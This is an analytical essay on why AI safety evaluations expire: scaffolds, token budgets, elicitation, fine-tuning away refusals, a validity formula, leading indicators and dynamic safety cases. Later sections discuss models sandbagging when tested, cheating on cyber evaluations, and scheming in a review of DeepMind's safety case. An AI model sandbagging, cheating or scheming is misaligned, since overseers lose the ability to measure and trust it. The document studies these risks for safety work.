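Glazunov and Brand made an early measurement that kept the model fixed and changed how it was tested. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 includes tests of finding and exploiting flaws in small programs, and Meta's researchers had concluded that language models still needed to improve. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard because a model received a program's whole source file and had to reply with only an input that would break the program, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything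 first. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a place to run Python scripts, let it take up to 16 steps, and automatically checked whether its solution worked.

Glazunov and Brand's headline result was an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests. This compares the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's original paper with the same model's score in Naptime after ten or more attempts, so it combines the effect of the scaffold with the effect of repeated attempts. They also reran the original prompt themselves, which allows a comparison at equal numbers of attempts.

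| GPT-4 Turbo | Attempts | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The Naptime scaffold made a very large difference on buffer overflows, even with a single attempt, and a much smaller one on the other group of tests. The published headline for that second group was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo's own starting score was 0.16. Many of the programs also crashed on almost any odd character, which gave the model an unintended shortcut. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the 0.76 fell to 0.55. The corrected rows in the table use the same crash detector with and without Naptime, so they better isolate the scaffold's effect.

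The gain also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 with twenty attempts, and Glazunov and Brand observe that smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls reliably. For a hazard analyst, this means that a scaffold that does almost nothing with one model may work well, unchanged, with the next.

Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what their result meant for real software, which may have no flaw to find. But the scaffold's successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, according to Willison in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The system was based around Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the Naptime tests.

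A much more recent comparison comes from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend both on solving the games and on how many actions a player needs compared with people. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

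The two best scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. At the lowest setting, "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent. The better scores also cost less. The run at maximum effort cost about $26,100 with the Standard harness and $17,300 with the Provider Adapter, because a model that retains its plans doesn't have to work them out again.

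Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the same set of games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With that same harness, the newer model raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The rest of the rise to 99.9 percent came from the change of harness.

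ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. A shared, minimal harness ranks models from different companies more fairly. The higher result is more relevant to hazard analysis because OpenAI uses both memory features in ChatGPT and Codex (its current coding product, not the 2021 model). Customers already had the stronger version while the public leaderboard showed the weaker one. However, these are puzzle games with fixed rules, and success depends heavily on remembering what happened earlier, so the same harness change would probably help much less with answering short questions.

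### The same model with a larger budget

AISI has studied the effect of changing only the computation budget. In cyber tests it ran with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A developer that stopped testing at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model, though a customer could have used it to complete them by spending a few more dollars.

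A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI's estimate for the most advanced models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The longer estimates are less certain. AISI cautioned that only six of the tasks behind its earlier horizon figures took people eight hours or more, and that it had timed few experts on them.

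Budgets have this effect because longer tasks need more computation. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even 100 million tokens may be too few to show the most a model can do in such exercises, since AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

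More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. AISI found a gain of about 25 percent on two software tests when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, although earlier results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, had suggested that the effect might not hold for all software engineering. The effect was also larger for newer models, so a test that keeps an old budget limit can underestimate a new model by more than it did the previous one.

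### Scaffolds and safe behaviour

Hazard analyses also rely on how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or avoids inventing facts. A scaffold might change that too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. He registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis in advance. The questions came from public tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The study had 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

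Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may then revise it. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and merges the results.

When models answered directly, 75.9 percent of the questions got a safe response. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points, and Gringras had decided beforehand that a change of up to 2 points was too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

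The map-reduce average combines very different results for different models. Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly less than one point. The effect also varied by test. Truthfulness fell from 83.5 to 64.2 percent, but scores on refusing the right requests improved. The average sycophancy score hardly changed because some models improved while others got worse. Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better on the same questions.

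Gringras found that much of the loss in safety came from missing answer options, not from splitting up the task itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split them up. The separate calls therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options that those calls had not been given. In a further experiment on 220 items, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points without any splitting, though part of that may come from the different ways of marking the two formats. When Gringras put the options back into every call, Opus 4.6 recovered 91 percent of what it had lost, DeepSeek 66 percent and GPT-5.2 40 percent. Llama 4 recovered none of its smaller loss on those questions.

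The experiment thus provides little support for a large general effect of scaffolds on safe behaviour. The choice of test accounted for 15.1 percent of the variation in the results, and the choice of scaffold for only 0.5 percent. Gringras wrote simple scaffolds for the experiment and used Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the test software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A small average effect can still hide a change that matters for a particular product. In the bias test, some questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a passage that leaves it open. With the critic, models did slightly better on the open questions, but their accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent when the passage contained the answer. In a related experiment, Gringras found that prompts calling for an aggressive check for bias made models more likely to reply that they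 could not tell. A company that adds a critic as a safeguard might well see its safety score hold steady while the product more often fails to give answers that are in the documents it receives.

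## How far can testing before release anticipate them?

Developers can try many of these techniques themselves before release. A tester who gives a model a debugger, a larger budget or a round of fine-tuning will find some of what customers would otherwise find later. Getting a model to show the most it can do in a test is called elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the target of elicitation as the score that the model would reach with about as much post-training enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out.

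### What testers do

Suppose the company with the code assistant wants to know how well its model could break into other people's computers. Its testers would go through roughly these steps:

1. Choose an attacker to imitate. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computation they can pay for.
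2. Remove the refusals. Anyone who steals or downloads a model can fine-tune its refusals away, so Shah and colleagues want tests on versions whose abilities no safeguard suppresses.
3. Run a baseline and a small pilot, then fix gross faults, such as a tool whose output the model cannot read.
4. Try out improvements on one set of tasks and measure them on another. Otherwise the testers may only be fitting their prompts to the answers.
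5. Raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI treats a score that is still climbing at the cut-off as a lower bound, and METR (2026) accepts a plain score only where extra spending hardly changes it.
6. Record the set-up with the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a capability claim without these details is only a claim about one test configuration.

The fifth step can be technically simple. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times what most tests allow. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the attempt if three in a row were effectively the same.

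Testers can stop raising the budget once the score levels off, but they have no similar signal for when to stop looking for better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Shah and colleagues write that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. They consider requiring testers to put in more effort, weighted by skill, than an attacker would, but reject this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

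Part of the difficulty is that attackers can build on other people's work. A developer's team may well try harder than any single attacker, but it tests for weeks or months. After release, thousands of people independently publish prompts and scaffolds for years, and an attacker can use the best of them for free.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can do. Its main example is the Naptime scaffold. The conclusion is right if "establish" means "prove". The paper also holds that a failed attempt to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is fair for a quick test but too strong for a thorough one. If skilled testers spend more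 money than most attackers have and still fail, it is less likely that there is an easy way to elicit the ability.

### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

OpenAI made a thorough attempt of this kind in 2025, before it published the parameters of its gpt-oss models. A developer has no meaningful way to intervene after such a release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of earlier open models mainly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the released version, which an attacker can change.

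Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mix of specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They saved professional-level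 challenges for the final test.

They compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI had judged below "High" capability in both subjects. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data for that task. The fine-tuned version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

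In hacking, the improvement on professional challenges was too small to distinguish from chance. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter one who must avoid detection on a live system.

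According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either subject. OpenAI then released the models.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues give three reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown security flaws. They used only basic scaffolds. They did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

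The simple scaffolds matter most for the years after release. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as misjudging a tool's time limit or giving up too soon. Better scaffolds can correct some weaknesses of this kind, so the hacking result will probably hold for less time than the biology result.

Comparing a model with others can also mislead over time. Each new open model may add only a little to what is already available, but a series of them may gradually reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

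### How long does a test result stay valid?

Since no test is sure to find a model's maximum capability, developers can keep a safety margin between the capability they measure and the level they judge dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also calls for one. *Safety Cases* (2024) is an early argument for a large margin. It argues that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is difficult to rule out that better scaffolds will make a released AI system dangerous.

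Shah and colleagues write that some developers set the buffer in months and others in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better training methods. The buffer is usually meant to give a developer time to prepare safeguards, since nobody can test a model continuously while it is still improving. Even if the developer stops training the model after release, the buffer can keep shrinking as people learn to get more out of the model. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, so a fourfold buffer could disappear without another large training run.

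A simple formula shows how long a result might last. Let m be the capability that the testers measured, and u the factor by which they understated it. Users can then already reach u × m on the day of release. Let D be the doubling time of what people can make the released model do. After t months they can reach u × m × 2^(t/D). The result expires when this equals the dangerous level L, which gives:

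t = D × log2(L / (u × m))

In an invented example, the testers find that the model can complete tasks that take an expert 4 hours (m = 4), and the company judges that a model able to complete 16-hour tasks would be dangerous (L = 16). The length of the tasks people can get the model to complete doubles every 8 months (D = 8).

| Understatement u | What users can already reach | Months until the result expires |
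|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 4 hours | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 hours | About 11 |
| 2.5 | 10 hours | About 5 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 0 |

A company that reviews its analysis every six months is in time if u is 1.5 but too late if u is 2.5. The measured capability is the same in every row, so the company cannot determine from the test result alone which row applies. Each doubling of u shortens the period by D, here 8 months.

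Large values of u are realistic. In AISI's cyber tests, a small token budget alone led to the most advanced models' performance being understated by a factor of about 7. With an understatement that large, the model in the invented example would already be past the dangerous level before release. A developer that already tests with large budgets and several scaffolds can expect a much smaller u, though it cannot know the value.

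The formula needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as hours of expert work or training computation. Percentage scores are unsuitable because a score of 60 percent cannot double. The formula also models progress as smooth, but a new scaffold can raise a model's abilities in a single day. It is therefore safer to use t as the latest date for a review than to assume that the model's abilities will not change before then.

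L is also missing for most developers, so they can't calculate how far they are from that level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. Eight of the companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical risk thresholds. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help that is.

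### Has anyone measured D?

The doubling times that people usually quote do not measure D, which concerns a single model that people keep finding new ways to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 for the length of task that models complete half the time. AISI estimated 4.7 months for cyber tasks, with a success rate of 80 percent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Both figures compare newer models with older ones, and newer models have usually had more or better training. D is probably longer, because the model gets no further training, but this is a guess, and D could be short for a while after someone invents a good scaffold.

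The published figures also depend on how many tokens testers let a model use. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so part of the apparent speed of progress comes from the choice of token limit.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of D. The closest work is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which uses a large and varied collection of models to estimate the best scores that developers reach after post-training for a given amount of initial training computation. This limit stayed stable over time for most tasks but kept moving for mathematical reasoning, which suggests that D may be long for many abilities and shorter for some. But the study compares different models, and a developer would want to know how a single model changed over time.

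Someone could measure D quite directly by leaving an open model unchanged and rerunning the same tasks every few months, each time with the best public scaffold and a large budget. This would cost far less than training a new model.

### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict what the best models would do about a year later in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They first fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to scores on tests for agents. They started from release dates because companies rarely publish how much computation goes into training.

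They made the forecast twice. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best published results from other people's scaffolds.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
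| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. The second score was already higher than the low forecast for the best models in January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would reach 90 percent around March 2026 with high elicitation, but nearly two years later, in January 2028, with the simple scaffold.

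The small gap on Cybench is not reassuring. Pimpale and colleagues think it was small because few people had yet tried hard to improve results on that test. Similarly, a developer that finds little difference between a model's ordinary and best scores may have reached the model's limit, or may not have tried hard enough to raise the score.

The forecast's date, January 2026, has passed, but SWE-bench Verified has become a poor way to judge it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that failed only those problems would score about 84 percent, below the high forecast of 87. A higher score would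 not clearly confirm the forecast either, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

Pimpale and colleagues also acknowledged that they had few leading models to work with and that some of their test periods were only two months long. They left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, so they expected their forecasts to be too low. Their lasting result is probably the gap between the two forecasts, which shows how much a prediction depends on the effort put into producing the data.

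### What tests could not measure by 2026

Some tests are now too easy. METR observes that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful when models become very capable. Its own tasks have this problem, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A tester who knows only that the time horizon m is at least 16 hours can calculate the longest time the result might remain valid, but not the shortest, which is the one that matters for safety. A developer in that position has to make harder tasks or stop arguing that the model lacks the ability.

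A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This increases u without any obvious sign in the score. Shah and colleagues regard active elicitation as a partial check because it can reveal abilities in a model that someone has adjusted to fail. But testers can't rely on prompts alone if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

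Cheating can distort a result in the other direction. A model that looks up a solution scores above its real skill at the task, so the calculated expiry date comes too early. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An expiry date that is too early is safer than one that is too late, but a tester who removes the points without asking how the model got around the rules may throw away evidence of another dangerous ability. To prevent cheating in their hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues had o3 list the websites that contained solutions and blocked them all. They saw no cheating with the browser.

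Some dangers have no test. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers monitor only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All 12 developers scored 10 percent or less on having a process to find new kinds of risk before release, and nine scored in the same range on monitoring for them afterwards. The scores are based on what the companies had written down, and their staff may do more in practice.

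Most of the companies also paid little attention in their policies to improvements made after training. Seven of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on describing how these improvements affect their assessments. Microsoft scored higher because it committed to retesting its models at least every six months to account for new fine-tuning and tools.

### What a margin covers

A safety margin is useful because it does not require anyone to predict the next technique. The company with the code assistant could not have known which scaffold its customers would build. To set a margin for hacking ability and a date for testing again, it would have needed only a test result, the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, and a cautious guess about how fast people would improve on the result.

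A margin may also offer some protection against hazards that nobody has listed, because a model's abilities tend to rise together. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. A model that does very badly on tests for every listed hazard is therefore likely to do badly on unlisted ones too. For this reason, people can be fairly confident that GPT-2 is safe without a complete list of hazards.

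That protection is weaker for the most advanced models, which are already good at many things. Their developers can no longer argue that the models are too incompetent in general to be dangerous, and a margin in biology gives little assurance about an ability in another field that nobody has thought to test. For example, the company had no reason to test the code assistant for connections to outsiders' computers (hazard H3) before the scaffold existed, so it has no m or L to put into the formula.

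Margins also fail when only the setting changes. If a customer connects the model to a live database, m stays the same but L falls, because a smaller mistake can now cause a loss.

Developers should therefore use margins to decide when to repeat tests for the hazards on their list. To decide when to review the list itself, they need a different kind of signal, such as a report that customers have connected the model to something new.

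## How can a safety analysis show that it has expired?

The company with the code assistant could have set up such a signal on the day of release. It would have written down its assumption that a person checks every suggestion, chosen something observable that would change once the assumption stopped being true, and decided in advance how to respond. Safety engineers have worked this way on aircraft equipment and NASA's Space Shuttle programme, and researchers have since adapted the idea to AI models.

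### Turning assumptions into warning signs

Industries have mostly looked for general leading indicators of accidents, such as a growing maintenance backlog. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) argues that decades of this work have brought little progress. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Shuttle just before it lost Columbia, and none helped predict the loss. Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on, some of which fail over time or were wrong from the start.

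Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers made it work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft fly at 600 knots at most. They also designed it for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, a density they assumed traffic might reach by 1990 and would not exceed in the following 20 years. An engineer who reads these assumptions knows which calculations to redo if traffic becomes denser, and knows to review them by about 2010 even if it doesn't.

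Analysts can draw such assumptions from every layer of an STPA. The most basic is that the listed hazards will not occur. If one does, Leveson wants a complete review of the safety work, even if nobody was hurt. Safeguards add further assumptions. For example, TCAS could distract a pilot during take-off, so its designers let pilots switch off its instructions to climb or descend. This is safe only if pilots do so just for take-off and certain landings, and someone has to check that they do.

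The control structure contains assumptions about who does what. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in a system whose safety depended on two controllers being on duty, pilots following the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) when it contradicted a controller, and airlines training them to do so. According to Leveson, the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for a while, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. Nobody had checked which instruction pilots followed. Checking the night roster or the training records would have shown that the safeguards were weakening before the collision.

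Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by considering whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life. She distrusts estimates of how likely such a failure is. Boeing, for instance, assumed that a type of battery failure on its 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. By her rule, OpenAI's rating of the Codex weapons hazard as "improbable" would not excuse anyone from watching the reason for that rating.

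She also distinguishes several ways of acting on an assumption. A shaping action helps keep it true. For example, the company could limit how fast a customer can send requests, which would make it impractical to run the assistant in a loop. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The company could, for instance, write approval software before any customer needs it. A signpost is a change that engineers expect and have already planned a response to, such as the company's own launch of a version with tools. For changes that nobody planned, people have to recheck the assumptions themselves.

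Every indicator needs a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. Leveson wants the response decided beforehand because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant also raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, so there was no early warning before the 1984 disaster. Leveson suggests that people outside the project may need to do the monitoring and decide on the response.

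The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Researchers used a related method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and the plant adopted 14. This shows that a structured search can find signs that operators consider useful, but not that it prevents accidents. Leveson describes her experience documenting the TCAS assumptions as anecdotal.

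### From assumptions to claims

Engineers use a hazard analysis to find out how harm could happen, and a safety case to argue that they have dealt with those hazards. In a safety case, they break down a top claim, such as "customers can use the assistant without serious damage to any computer system", into smaller claims and support each one with evidence.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to connect these claims to data from the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. Each indicator belongs to one claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as false. A claim can still be false while its indicator stays within the limit. Collisions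 are a lagging indicator because they reveal a fault only after the harm. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, so engineers also need leading ones, which can include unexpected activations of an emergency system.

In the basic form of this scheme, months of readings within the limit don't strengthen a claim until experts review them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a rule for updating confidence in a claim from data collected in operation.

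Cârlan and colleagues (2024) brought these methods to advanced AI in their Dynamic Safety Case Management System. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a way to link claims to the current state of a system and to revise them semi-automatically. For the claim that the code assistant cannot break into a well-defended network, the process would go roughly like this:

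1. The developer writes the claim as a checkable argument. It links the claim to the model version, the tools and the test result it depends on, in a form that software can compare with the system as it is now.
2. It attaches a safety performance indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold.
3. Software marks the claim as broken when the score crosses the threshold, or as doubtful when the model version or the tools no longer match.
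4. The software follows the links upwards and marks every claim that relied on this one.
5. People find the cause and decide whether to supply new evidence, narrow the claim or restrict the product.

The choice in the last step depends on how much the risk has grown. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues give examples of increasing severity: driving more slowly, avoiding certain areas, and taking the whole fleet off the road. An AI developer could similarly lower usage limits, switch off a tool or withdraw the model.

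Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. This suggests that developers can write such an argument in checkable form. But a template involves no real customers or incidents, so the demonstration cannot show how many broken claims the system would catch in use, how many false alarms it would raise, or how much work it would save. Software can detect a changed score far more easily than it can judge whether the test measured the right ability. People would probably still have to make that judgement, which limits how much work automation can save.

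### Three assumptions for the code assistant

The table applies the method to the code assistant, using invented thresholds. The company could have written the entries marked R at release, and would add the entry marked S once it knew about the scaffold.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: A person reads each suggestion before a machine runs it | The time between a reply and the next request from the same account | 20 requests in a row, each within two seconds of the last reply | Slow the account down, call the customer within two working days, and redraw the control structure if a scaffold is in use |
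| R: The model cannot complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours | The longest task it completes with the best public scaffold and a large budget, tested every three months | 8 hours | Refuse hacking requests from unvetted accounts and run a full retest within a month |
| S: An authorised person reads each delete command before approving it | Harmless dummy commands, mixed in with the real ones, that a careful reader would refuse | More than 1 of 20 dummy commands approved in a month | Block delete commands on live data until the customer has changed its approval process |

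The request-timing indicator could have revealed the scaffold soon after customers began using it, but it isn't conclusive. It would raise a false alarm if a customer used a program to send a batch of unrelated questions and read the answers later, and it would miss a slow scaffold. The company should therefore call the customer before doing anything drastic.

The threshold for the hacking test must be well below the dangerous level to leave time for a response. Suppose that what people can do with the model doubles every 8 months, and that they can already do 1.5 times as much as the testers measured. By the validity formula, a result of 8 hours would leave the company a little over three months. If the testers have understated the model's ability by a factor of two, the company has no time left.

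The dummy commands test the approver's attention directly, but 20 a month is a small sample. An approver who wrongly accepts 2 percent of them would cross the threshold in about 6 percent of months. One who accepts 10 percent would cross it in about 61 percent, so the company might need two or three months to notice. A larger sample would give a clearer answer but interrupt approvers more often. The approvals also take place on customers' computers, so the company can't see this data unless the customers agree to share it.

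### Review by date, by event or by measurement

A trigger is anything that requires someone to reopen the analysis. Most triggers in the company's table are based on measurements, but a date or an event can also be a trigger.

| Trigger | Example for the code assistant | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A review every three months | Works even if nobody has noticed a change | The analysis can be wrong until the next date |
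| Event | A new model version, a new tool or a reported incident | Prompts a review at once, and the reason for it is clear | Somebody has to know about the event |
| Measurement | Rapid requests from one account | Can reveal gradual changes and changes made by others | Covers only what the company measures |

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a date trigger in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023): developers would repeat a light assessment about every three months. If an assumption fails at a random moment and is caught at the next review, the analysis will have been wrong for about six weeks on average. A full analysis would be impractical at that frequency, since Google's pilot of STPA alone took five months. Each quarter, developers could instead check the written assumptions and rerun a few tests, and do a full analysis only if something had changed.

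To use event triggers, developers need a list of the events that count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI systems that act physically, gives a list that includes fine-tuning, new tools, changes to the network, new users or tasks, and newly discovered hazards. After any of these, a claim that a system is safe to deploy can lapse without an obvious failure. Small changes may need only a few targeted tests, while a change in what a machine can physically do may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

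A list like this is most useful for changes the developer makes itself. The company did not know that its customers had added tools, and it would have no change record for a clever new prompt that spreads online.

Event triggers also fail when nobody has defined which changes are important enough to require an update. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's safety framework, under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. They welcome the monitoring but want more detail on what would make an update necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certificate specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and the criteria for which changes require a new evaluation. It also recommends checking faster-changing things more often, with constant automatic monitoring for user behaviour and software settings but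 not for slower-moving matters.

The three kinds of trigger work best together. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a period of validity. People review the evidence when that period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. They do not have to keep rerunning every test, and the end date ensures a review even if everyone missed a change.

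### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation, and they used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

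*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search for doubts that could overturn a conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns, so that they would not influence one another. Later they worked out ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft.

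The reviewers found the limits on the safety case's validity too informal. DeepMind's researchers had said the case would cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but had not tied this to anything measurable. A measurable limit matters because developers are trying to improve many of the abilities that would undermine the case. A model that understands its situation is a better agent, and the planning and creativity it would need for stealth are also useful for ordinary work. The reviewers want such a case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

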